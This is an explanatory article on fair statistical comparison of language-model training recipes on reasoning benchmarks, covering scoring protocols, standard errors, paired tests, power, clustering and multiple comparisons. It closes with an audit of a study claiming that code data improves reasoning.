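# Comparing training recipes fairly on reasoning benchmarks for language models: logic, code, law, science and analogy

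## What is compared when two training recipes are tested on reasoning

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* that a language model trained on text and computer code scored 40.90% on a logic test, while one trained only on text scored 36.36%. The gain of 4.54 percentage points appears to represent one more correct answer.

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues; chatbots run on large ones. Developers train a model by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions fit a large body of text. The training recipe is everything that determines how the model is trained: the data, their order and amount, the method and the settings. To test whether changing the recipe helps, researchers commonly train two versions of a model, give both the same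 standard test, called a benchmark, and credit the higher score to the change. Each version is called an arm of the experiment, as in a medical trial.

Ma and colleagues (2024) studied whether code helps a model reason, and at which stage of training to add it. The idea that code helps is popular. In their survey *Code to Think, Think to Code*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that code supplies "structured patterns that guide logical thinking", and they cite Ma and colleagues' study as part of their evidence.

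The study covered five domains. The logic questions come from Huang, Bai and colleagues' *C-Eval*, a collection of 13,948 Chinese exam questions. One logic question gives three teachers' predictions about a sports test, only one of which is true, and asks who failed. For code, the model judges whether a snippet answers a programmer's query and writes short Python programs on request. The law questions come from China's National Judicial Examination; one asks whether translating an article without the writer's consent is infringement. The science questions require several steps of reasoning and some outside knowledge. The analogy questions, from a civil service examination, give a set of terms and ask which other set has the same relationship. For example, speed, time and distance match interest rate, principal and interest.

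### How training proceeds

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A tokenizer, which developers fix before training starts, cuts the text into tokens from a set vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model goes through the text and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the quantity

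L = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where the x's are the tokens and Θ stands for the weights. In words, it is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really followed. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good responses. Ma and colleagues used about 400,000 such pairs, ranging from questions about DNA to requests for Python functions. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works best when a machine can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass a test.

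Current training recipes have many parts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom them to long documents. The "Think" version also went through instruction tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. It writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.1% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, while the previous generation's instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 13.3%. The two recipes differ in so many ingredients that the gain cannot be attributed to any one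 of them from these scores alone.

### Small runs before large ones

Developers compare recipes on small models because they cannot afford to try each one at full size. Training the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices, and the team had worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. If a small comparison leads developers to choose the worse recipe, they will use it in the expensive run.

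Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested in *DataDecide* how often comparing two data recipes on small models gives the same winner as comparing them on 1-billion-parameter models. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 data recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three runs for each combination. The winner at 150 million parameters matched the winner at 1 billion in about 80% of recipe pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

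That is decent value for the money, but counting correctly ordered pairs is a lenient measure. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, describes a ranking that puts the worst of the 25 data sets first and all the others in their proper order. It gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, which makes it 92% accurate, but a team that trusted it would train on the worst data set and get a model 7.6 points less accurate than one trained on the best. None of the rankings from the smaller model sizes had more than 89% of pairs in the right order.

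### How a question becomes a score

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions answered correctly. It depends on both the model and the evaluation protocol, which includes the prompt, the scoring method and the software. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord et al., 2024) illustrates the protocol choices with a school science question that asks whether the Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

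Under likelihood scoring, the evaluator appends each option to the question and reads off the probability the model gives to those words, instead of having the model write an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 0.15 to iron, 0.12 to magma, 0.02 to basalt and 0.01 to quartz. Iron has the highest probability and is correct, so the model gets the point. This rule puts long answers at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the probability by another factor below one, so evaluators often divide the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length. Dividing by the number of letters gives ln(0.15)/4 = −0.47 for iron and ln(0.12)/5 = −0.42 for magma. Magma now scores highest, so the model gets the question wrong even though its probabilities haven't changed.

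Gu and colleagues list four conventions: no correction, division by tokens, division by characters, and comparison with the probability of the same answer without the question. Ma and colleagues used a per-token rule, choosing the option with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable its tokens are on average under the model. Other evaluators label the options A, B, C and D in the prompt and compare only the probabilities of those letters.

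Under generative scoring, the model is given the lettered options and writes a reply, and a program searches the reply for a letter. "The core is mostly iron and nickel, so B" earns the point. "Mostly iron" may earn nothing if the program looks only for letters. The prompt on the *C-Eval* page of the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, therefore specifies the exact form of the last line. Huang and colleagues often could not extract the letter when they asked models to reason step by step without worked examples, so they left that setting out of their results.

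Generative scoring lets the model write out a chain of thought. It also makes the score partly random, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A number called the evaluation seed fixes those draws. With a different seed, the model may answer the same question differently, so many evaluators average over several tries and report pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly on a single try.

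### The effect of a recipe

Training also involves chance. A training seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs of one recipe with different seeds produce different models. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained Google's early language model BERT 25 times for *The MultiBERTs*, which distinguishes the artifact, one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. A claim such as "code improves reasoning" is about a procedure, even though benchmarks measure artifacts.

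Their definition of the difference between two procedures carries over with one addition. Let y be 1 if a model answers a question correctly on a given try and 0 if it does not. The expected score of recipe A, written θ(A), is the average of y over all the training runs that the recipe could produce, all the questions of the kind that the benchmark samples, and all the answers that the model could write. (The last average is the addition, and likelihood scoring does without it.) The effect of changing from recipe A to recipe B is then

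δ = θ(B) − θ(A)

where A and B are the same in everything except the ingredient under study.

No experiment observes δ directly. Researchers observe a gap D between two percentages, typically from one run per arm and a limited set of questions. To see what else D can contain, write the expected score as θ(x, c, m), where x is the ingredient (a for text only, b for text with code), c is the rest of the recipe and m is the evaluation protocol. Let the text arm have c and m, and the code arm c′ and m′. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

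D = [θ(b, c, m) − θ(a, c, m)] + [θ(b, c′, m) − θ(b, c, m)] + [θ(b, c′, m′) − θ(b, c′, m)] + ε

The first bracket is δ, the second is the effect of everything else that differed between the arms, the third is the effect of a difference in measurement, and ε is chance. Any observed gap could therefore come from one or more of the last three rather than from δ. Because the first bracket also contains c and m, the effect of code on reasoning depends on the size of the model, the body of text and the scoring method.

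### Three other ways to get a gap

**Two recipes can differ in more than the change being tested.** Ma and colleagues added about 50 gigabytes of Python to 100 gigabytes of text. In this additive design, the arm with code also trains on more data, so they trained another arm with 50 extra gigabytes of text as a control. The text-only and code arms they compared also had different tokenizers, one with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens and the other with 130,044. A fixed-budget design replaces some of the text with code, so both arms train on the same number of tokens, but the code arm then reads less text. Models released by different companies are even harder to compare because they differ in data, optimizer and design at once, so Magnusson and colleagues trained their own.

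In a matched comparison, the training recipes differ only in the ingredient under study. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this, with fourteen models that share their architecture, data set, training budget and starting weights but use different tokenizers. Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a researcher can equalize the number of tokens, as TokSuite does, or the amount of text, but not both. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) also analyses a set of models trained on the same documents, whose training length ranges from 9.0 to 10.5 billion tokens and whose size ranges from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters.

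It is less clear whether a tokenizer alone could move a reasoning score by several points. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers 123 models with 54 tokenizers and finds an effect in every language, but much of its evidence concerns bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this measure correlates only weakly with task scores across tokenizers. The strongest correlation on their four benchmarks was −0.30, for a test of school mathematics.

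Published scores for the same model on the same test can differ because they were measured differently. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Meta's Llama3-8B has 60.2% in one source and 78.6% in another, while the older Llama2-13B has 59.4% and 67.6% in the same two sources. The newer model therefore leads by 0.8 or 11 points, depending on the source, and taking one number from each source could make the lead look like 19 points. Both sources put 25 example questions in the prompt, but one scored the text of the answers and the other scored the answer letters.

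An identical protocol can still treat two arms unequally if their tokenizers differ. Schaeffer and Koyejo consider an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, so its average loss per token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. That loss is 10.6 for a vocabulary of 40,000 and 11.8 for one of 130,044, so perplexities from the two arms are not comparable. Accuracy is safer because it compares options within one model, where the vocabulary size cancels out. However, the number of tokens in each option does not cancel, and the accuracy of untrained models on answer texts still shifted by up to a few points as the vocabulary grew, compared with a gap of only four and a half points on the logic test.

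**Chance produced the difference.** A different training seed, sample of questions or evaluation seed would have given a different D. Magnusson and colleagues found that accuracy can have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across runs of a single recipe at a billion parameters. Small models may also do no better than guessing on hard benchmarks, which yields 25% on C-Eval's four-option questions. Any gap between two arms is then mostly due to differences in their guesses. Ettinger and colleagues responded by pooling related benchmarks, adding questions to the noisy ones and dropping some benchmarks. More questions and more training runs shrink ε but don't change the second and third brackets, so a very large experiment with mismatched arms will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

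## What statistics says about a small difference in scores

Suppose models A and B each try the same 500 test questions once. A answers 350 correctly (70%) and B answers 365 correctly (73%), a lead of 3 percentage points for B. Statistics can estimate the size of ε, the part of such a gap that comes from chance, and so indicate whether B would probably lead again on new questions of the same kind.

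### The standard error of a score and of a gap

As before, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the share that the model would get right over an endless supply of such questions. The variance of y is the average of y² minus the square of the average of y. Since y² equals y when y is 0 or 1, the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and p, is the square root of the result:

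SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30/500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points, for A and 1.99 points for B. On a test of this size, the score roughly follows a normal distribution around p, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. A's 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 66% to 74%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions next to every benchmark score.

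If A and B had answered different questions, their errors would be independent and their variances would add. The standard error of the gap would be √(0.0205² + 0.0199²) = 0.0285, or about 2.9 points. The 3-point gap is 1.05 times that. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 29% of the time. That percentage is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result significant when it is below 5%.

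But A and B answered the same questions, which makes a much sharper comparison possible. Suppose the individual answers look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 325 | 25 |
| A wrong | 40 | 110 |

Let d be B's mark minus A's on each question. It is 1 on 40 questions, −1 on 25 and 0 on the other 435, where the models did equally well. The average of d is 15/500 = 0.03, the same gap as before. The average of d² is 65/500 = 0.13, so the variance of d is 0.13 − 0.03² = 0.1291, and the paired standard error is √(0.1291/500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points.

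The improvement comes from a covariance term that the unpaired formula leaves out:

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Here their marks have a correlation of 0.68, which cuts the standard error by 44%. The reduction can be much smaller. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measures it for image classifiers tested on original and altered pictures. Pairing cut the standard error by about 40% when the alterations were digital, but by less than 10% under extreme recapture, where accuracy on the altered pictures had collapsed.

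*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on paired data. The test uses only the 65 questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the models are equally good, each of those questions is a coin toss between them. Sixty-five tosses give 32.5 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √65/2 = 4.03. B was right on 40 of the questions, which is 1.86 standard deviations above that average and gives a p-value of about 0.06. (The usual formula gives the square of this distance, (40 − 25)²/65 = 3.46.) Computing the coin-toss probabilities exactly, instead of approximating them with a bell curve, gives a p-value of about 0.08. Both results favour B, but neither is conclusive.

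Readers cannot run this test from two published percentages, so the question-by-question results are worth releasing. With scores of 70% and 73%, the exact p-value is 0.00006 if B was right wherever A was right and on 15 more questions. If the models' correct answers overlapped as little as those scores allow, exactly one model was right on 285 questions, and the p-value is 0.37.

### How many questions a small gap needs

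Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach significance, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of repeated experiments to clear that bar, the true gap δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So δ must equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for the number of questions gives

n = 2.8² × Var(d)/δ²

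If exactly one of the two models is right on 13% of questions, as with A and B, detecting a true gap of 2 points requires about 2,500 questions (7.85 × 0.1296/0.02²). With 500 questions, a test would detect a true 2-point gap only 24% of the time.

Even that may be optimistic, because it depends on how often the models split. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question and found that the variance of d is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's marks. At 70% accuracy that is 0.21, so a typical pair splits on about 21% of questions. Two arms of one training experiment may well split less often, but researchers should check. The table gives the approximate number of questions needed when A's true accuracy is 70%.

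| True gap | Paired, models split on 13% | Paired, models split on 21% | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10,200 | 16,500 | 32,600 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 4,100 | 8,100 |
| 3 points | 1,100 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 5 points | 400 | 650 | 1,250 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Miller advises test makers to write at least 1,000 questions, based on a worked example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. Judging by the table, the advice still seems about right, or a little low.

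Many benchmarks are too small to detect small improvements reliably. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement that each benchmark in GLUE, a suite of language tasks, could detect with 80% power. For WNLI, which has 147 questions, it was 5.3 points, but papers claiming a new record had improved on their baselines by an average of only 1.7. They also estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements they surveyed came from adequately powered comparisons. Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, in which exact paired tests found no significant difference between any two adjacent entries in the top thirty.

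Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. Suppose B's true lead over A is 2 points. With 500 questions, the observed lead must exceed about 3.2 points to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true lead. The average significant result is about 4.1 points, twice the true lead. If the true lead were only half a point, about one significant result in five would favour the wrong model. Card and colleagues warn that the published record becomes misleading when journals print only significant findings. A surprisingly large gain on a small test may therefore be exaggerated.

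### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

So far each model has had one try at each question. Under generative scoring a second try may end differently, so write x for a model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. Two kinds of luck then affect its score. The test may happen to contain questions with high values of x (question noise), and the model may do better or worse on the day than its x values would suggest (answer noise). Miller shows that the two variances add. For a paired comparison with K tries per question,

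Var(gap) = [Var(x_B − x_A) + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K]/n

where σ² is a model's average answer variance, x(1 − x) averaged over the questions. More tries shrink only the answer noise, while more questions shrink both.

Suppose that, of the 0.129 variance in the running example, 0.104 is answer noise and 0.025 is question noise. Four tries per question would cut the standard error from 1.6 points to 1.0, and ten would cut it to 0.84, but no number of tries could bring it below 0.71. Asking each model 5,000 different questions once would require as many answers as asking 500 questions ten times and would give a standard error of 0.51, but someone would have to write the additional questions.

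That split is invented, but it resembles what Wang measured. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half that from the answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison of single tries can detect gaps of about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

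The balance differs between tests, even those with the same average score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One involves answering questions about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether a logical argument is valid. The models were less consistent across repeated tries at the same question on the logic task, while their results varied more between questions on the table task. Extra tries at each question would therefore improve precision more on the logic task.

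Making the model always choose its most probable answer removes answer noise, but the score is still uncertain, as Miller explains. Likelihood scoring, as in the multiple-choice tests of Ma and colleagues, also gives the model the same mark every time. Take true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one random try per question, the total variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from the answers. If the model always picks its most probable answer, it is certain to be right on questions where its chance was above one half and certain to be wrong where it was below. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from the questions, so averaging over more tries can't reduce it. Miller suggests giving the model partial credit equal to the probability it assigns to the right answer, which leaves only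 the 1/12 from the questions.

Question noise is easy to overlook because repeating a test never reveals it. Wang points out that every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) answers the same questions, so a set that happens to suit one arm will suit it every time. This can mislead developers, who often conclude that an arm is better because it leads at every checkpoint. In one pair of runs on SWE-bench Verified, where one arm led throughout, an unpaired analysis did not detect a difference. A paired analysis put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each question over five neighbouring checkpoints raised that to 3.5.

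### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage, or versions of one problem with different numbers, are not. A model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. When questions come in groups of m, and marks within a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

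1 + (m − 1)ρ

Grouping makes no difference when ρ = 0, and each group counts as a single question when ρ = 1. For a comparison of two models, ρ is the correlation between the differences d within a group. If the 500 questions in the running example came in 100 groups of five with ρ = 0.3, the variance would grow by a factor of 2.2. The standard error would rise from 1.6 to 2.4 points, and the p-value from 0.06 to 0.21.

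Miller gives a formula for calculating clustered standard errors directly from the scores, and applies it to Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the naive one.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details such as the numbers. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, and tasks from the same repository are much less alike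 than problems from the same template, with a typical ρ of about 0.03. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters, because they estimate the variation between clusters from those in the test. With ten templates, resampling whole templates produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value 85% of the time. With tasks from only one repository, the intervals never contained it, because a single cluster can't show how clusters differ. Qiu addresses this by estimating ρ beforehand from other questions or from earlier models' results. This brought the coverage of single-try scores back to between 93% and 98%.

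### Small tests

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the bell curve only as an approximation, which gets worse as tests get smaller. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of tests with known accuracies and counted how often each kind of confidence interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed marks many times, were also too narrow.

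The usual interval goes wrong because its width is calculated from the observed score. A model that gets 20 out of 20 has an estimated variance of 1 × 0 = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model is perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true accuracy p for which the observed score would be unsurprising, using the standard error for that p. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A simple Bayesian method, which treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely before updating on the results, also gives a lower limit of 84%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single score.

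For paired comparisons on small tests, they recommend a Bayesian model of both sets of scores, because none of the non-Bayesian intervals they tried contained the true value as often as its stated confidence level. When the only question is whether the models differ at all, the exact version of McNemar's test is a safe alternative. It depends on the number of splits, meaning questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The running example has 500 questions but only 65 splits, so the exact and approximate p-values differ (0.08 against 0.06). If there are only five splits and one model wins them all, the exact p-value is still 0.06. Ma and colleagues' logic test, where the whole gain appears to be one extra right answer, may have very few splits.

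### Several recipes, five domains

A study that compares four training recipes in five domains can run thirty pairwise tests, six in each domain. If the recipes were all equally good, one or two of these tests would come out significant at the 5% level on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. They aren't independent, because each recipe appears in several pairs, but the risk is roughly that large. If a paper reports only the best of the thirty results, readers can't tell how much to discount it.

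The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the thirty would need a p-value below 0.0017. Detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power would then take about 5,100 questions per domain instead of 2,500. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by 30, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings.

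Both methods require a complete list of the tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, applies Benjamini-Hochberg across a stated set of primary tests and labels the remaining analyses exploratory. A study of code and reasoning could likewise name one main comparison, such as the average gain over all five domains, before anyone sees the scores.

A non-significant result does not prove that two recipes are equally good. *BudgetBench* (2026) notes that an interval containing zero "establishes neither equality nor equivalence". B's lead over A could be anything from −0.1 to 6.1 points, and a 6-point gain would be valuable to a developer. To show that two models are practically equal, researchers must choose a margin they consider negligible, say 2 points, and then show that all the plausible gaps lie inside it. With the same rate of splits, that takes about 2,800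 questions even if the true gap is zero.

The same mistake is possible when comparing domains. Suppose code data raises scores by 4 points on a programming test, which is significant, and by 3 points on a law test, which is not, each with a standard error of 1.6. The two gains differ by 1 point, with a standard error of about 2.3, so there is no evidence that code helps one domain more than the other. These results therefore don't support the conclusion that code helps with programming but not with law.

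### Whether benchmark questions are a sample at all

Every calculation that includes question noise assumes that the questions are a random draw from a larger population. Miller explicitly assumes that each test's questions come from an infinite "super-population", because the aim is to measure a skill. Wang agrees, but allows exceptions where the particular questions matter in themselves, such as a driving theory test with a published question list, or a famous open problem.

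Other statisticians treat the benchmark as the whole population. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) do this in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* to estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from a fraction of its questions. The error then comes only from the questions left out, and it vanishes once the evaluator uses every question, as *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) notes in its derivation. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The model scores exactly 50% on every repeat of the test, but on 500 questions the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points.

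Whether a lead is significant can depend on whether the claim covers only the questions tested or also others like them. In the running example, with ten tries per question, answer noise alone gives the gap a standard error of 0.46 points, and adding the noise from the choice of questions raises it to 0.84. A lead of 1.2 points would then be significant for these 500 questions but not for questions like them. NIST uses "benchmark accuracy" for the fixed set and "generalized accuracy" for the wider population of questions, and notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Pooling all the tries as if they were separate questions is unsuitable for both. Ye cites an analysis of repeated coding tests in which the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems.

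The larger population of questions is the right target for measuring the effect of a training recipe, because "code improves reasoning" is a claim about more than one list of exam questions. Ye, who develops methods for the fixed benchmark, accepts that general questions about reasoning usually concern this larger population. The more serious objection is that no one drew the benchmark questions at random. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that test prompts are generally not a random sample from the distribution of interest, which depends on what the user wants the model for.

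Li's audit suggests how much material benchmarks can leave out, though it covers search, recommendation and databases of facts rather than reasoning. Seven of the ten benchmarks left out between 20% and 99.97% of the material they came from. Li put the missing entries back into one of them and compared 15 pairs of models. One pair changed places, and only on one of two measures. This is weak evidence that selection changes rankings, because Li did not correct the intervals for 15 comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction, one of the two intervals that define the reversal would include zero. Still, a standard error accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, not for questions that the test makers would never have picked. For claims about reasoning in general, it is best treated as the minimum uncertainty.

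### Two models or two recipes

All of these formulas treat A and B as finished models, so they leave out variation between training runs. With a million questions, the standard error of the gap between A and B would shrink to 0.04 points, but a second training run of the same two recipes could still put A ahead. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked mathematics problems that shared either a method or a topic with the test, using three training seeds. They calculated paired intervals by resampling the test problems. They state that these intervals are conditional on the trained models and exclude variation between training seeds, which they report separately.

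## An audit of one study across the five domains

When Ma and colleagues began their study, most of the evidence that code helps a model reason came from comparing existing models. One large evaluation had found that the code-trained model code-cushman-001 reasoned better than models trained on ordinary language, and Google's PaLM, with 5% code in its training data, could reason step by step. Ma and colleagues objected that these models differed in size and amount of data, and that many training details were unknown. So they pretrained a model with the same number of layers as an existing text-only model, using the same kinds of text plus code. This was an improvement on comparing existing models, and they published enough detail for others to check the result.

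### The models and their scores

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of Chinese language models with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 200 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues used the two smaller ones as their text-only models, then trained the 2.6-billion-parameter CodePanGu from scratch on text and Python.

Five of the six tests are multiple choice. For a logic or law question, a program puts each option into a template ("The answer: …, can answer the following questions: …") and picks the option whose completed text has the lowest perplexity. The prompt contains no worked examples. CosQA, which tests whether a code snippet answers a programmer's query, works the same way with two options, correct and wrong. In the sixth test, MBPP, the model writes short Python programs for 427 tasks. The output is scored with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts how many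 short runs of words the output shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Text, 2.6B | Text, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B | Text plus 50GB more text, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval logic | 36.36 | 45.45 | 40.90 | 36.36 |
| JEC-QA (law) | 27.00 | 27.00 | 28.70 | 27.20 |
| ScienceQA | 45.93 | 45.18 | 46.06 | 45.96 |
| E-KAR (analogy) | 32.24 | 35.52 | 36.12 | 32.54 |
| CosQA (code questions) | 47.02 | 46.85 | 50.50 | 46.69 |
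| MBPP (BLEU) | 0.52 | 1.34 | 5.06 | 0.45 |

The code arm beat the text arm of the same size on all six tests and beat the much larger text model on every test but logic. Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining improves general reasoning. They added that it may help more than extra parameters for code tasks on a tight budget.

These tests are also unlikely to measure the effect of 50 gigabytes of Python with any precision, because they barely separate the larger text model from the small one. The larger model has five times as many parameters and, going by the settings that Zeng and colleagues list, processed about 88 billion tokens against 37 billion. (Ma and colleagues write that it had a larger body of text, but Zeng and colleagues trained both on the same 100 gigabytes, so the larger model must have gone over them more often.) It also predicts held-out web text better, with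 a perplexity of 17.69 against 19.33. Yet it only ties with the small text model on law, and does slightly worse on science and CosQA.

### What else differed between the arms

The two 2.6-billion-parameter arms have the same number of layers, the same layer widths and the same initial learning rate. Several other things differ:

| | Text arm | Code arm |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained it | The PanGu-α team | Ma and colleagues |
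| Text | The team's own 100GB | 100GB rebuilt from the same kinds of source |
| Code | None | About 50GB of Python |
| Vocabulary | 40,000 tokens | 130,044 tokens |
| Attention heads per layer | 40 | 32 |
| Optimizer setting β₂ | 0.999 | 0.95 |

Attention heads are the parallel units each layer uses to relate tokens to one another, and β₂ controls how quickly the optimizer discounts the size of earlier gradients. Neither difference seems likely to change a reasoning score much, though the study didn't test either one.

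The difference in training text is harder to dismiss. The PanGu-α team was still considering whether to release its data, so Ma and colleagues collected documents from the same kinds of source (encyclopedias, news, e-books, web pages and public data sets) and filtered them by nearly the same rules. That is probably as close as an outside group could get. But the two collections still differ, and results on a test of Chinese law or general knowledge may depend on which pages each one included.

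The code arm uses the vocabulary of another Chinese model, ChatGLM, which turns a run of spaces into a single token. This is a sensible choice for code because Python programs rely on indentation. But each extra vocabulary entry needs its own row of 2,560 weights, so the 90,044 extra entries add about 230 million. This makes the code arm nearly 9% larger than its labelled size, before counting any separate weights in the output layer.

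More data could also have helped by itself. Zeng and colleagues report that their models' training loss was still falling when training stopped, and call the models under-trained. The code arm's loss ended lower, at about 2.25 against 2.64, but these averages cover different vocabularies and material, so they don't show which model learned more.

Ma and colleagues addressed this problem in an appendix to the conference version. They trained the text model on another 50 gigabytes of text (last column of the first table), and its scores hardly changed. This is the best control in the study, and it is evidence against the idea that the quantity of data explains the code arm's lead. Judging from the description, it doesn't control for the vocabulary, the rebuilt text or the optimizer.

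That control's scores are also unusually close to the original's. Converted to numbers of correct answers by the method described below, they differ by two questions on law, one on analogy and two on CosQA. Two models trained separately usually disagree on many more questions than that, so their totals differ by chance. If these two disagreed as often as typical pairs do, totals this close on all three tests would occur about once in 300 times. Perhaps Ma and colleagues continued training the downloaded model instead of starting again. If so, the control differs in one more way from the code arm, which they trained from scratch.

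### Recounting the answers

The paper's logic scores of 31.82%, 36.36%, 40.90% and 45.45% correspond to 7, 8, 9 and 10 correct answers out of 22. The 4.54-point gain on logic therefore appears to come from one more correct answer.

Ma and colleagues do not state how many logic questions they used, so 22 is an inference, but the construction of the benchmark supports it. Huang and colleagues split each C-Eval subject into validation and test sets in a ratio of 1 to 9, and they keep the test answers private. Ma and colleagues used development sets wherever test sets were not public. EvalScope lists 22 logic questions in the validation set. Hugging Face lists 204 in the test set and 231 in total, but no whole number of right answers out of 204 gives 36.36%, and none out of 231 gives 40.90%. Huang and colleagues warn that, with so few validation questions per subject, accuracy on a single subject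 "may not yield significant insights".

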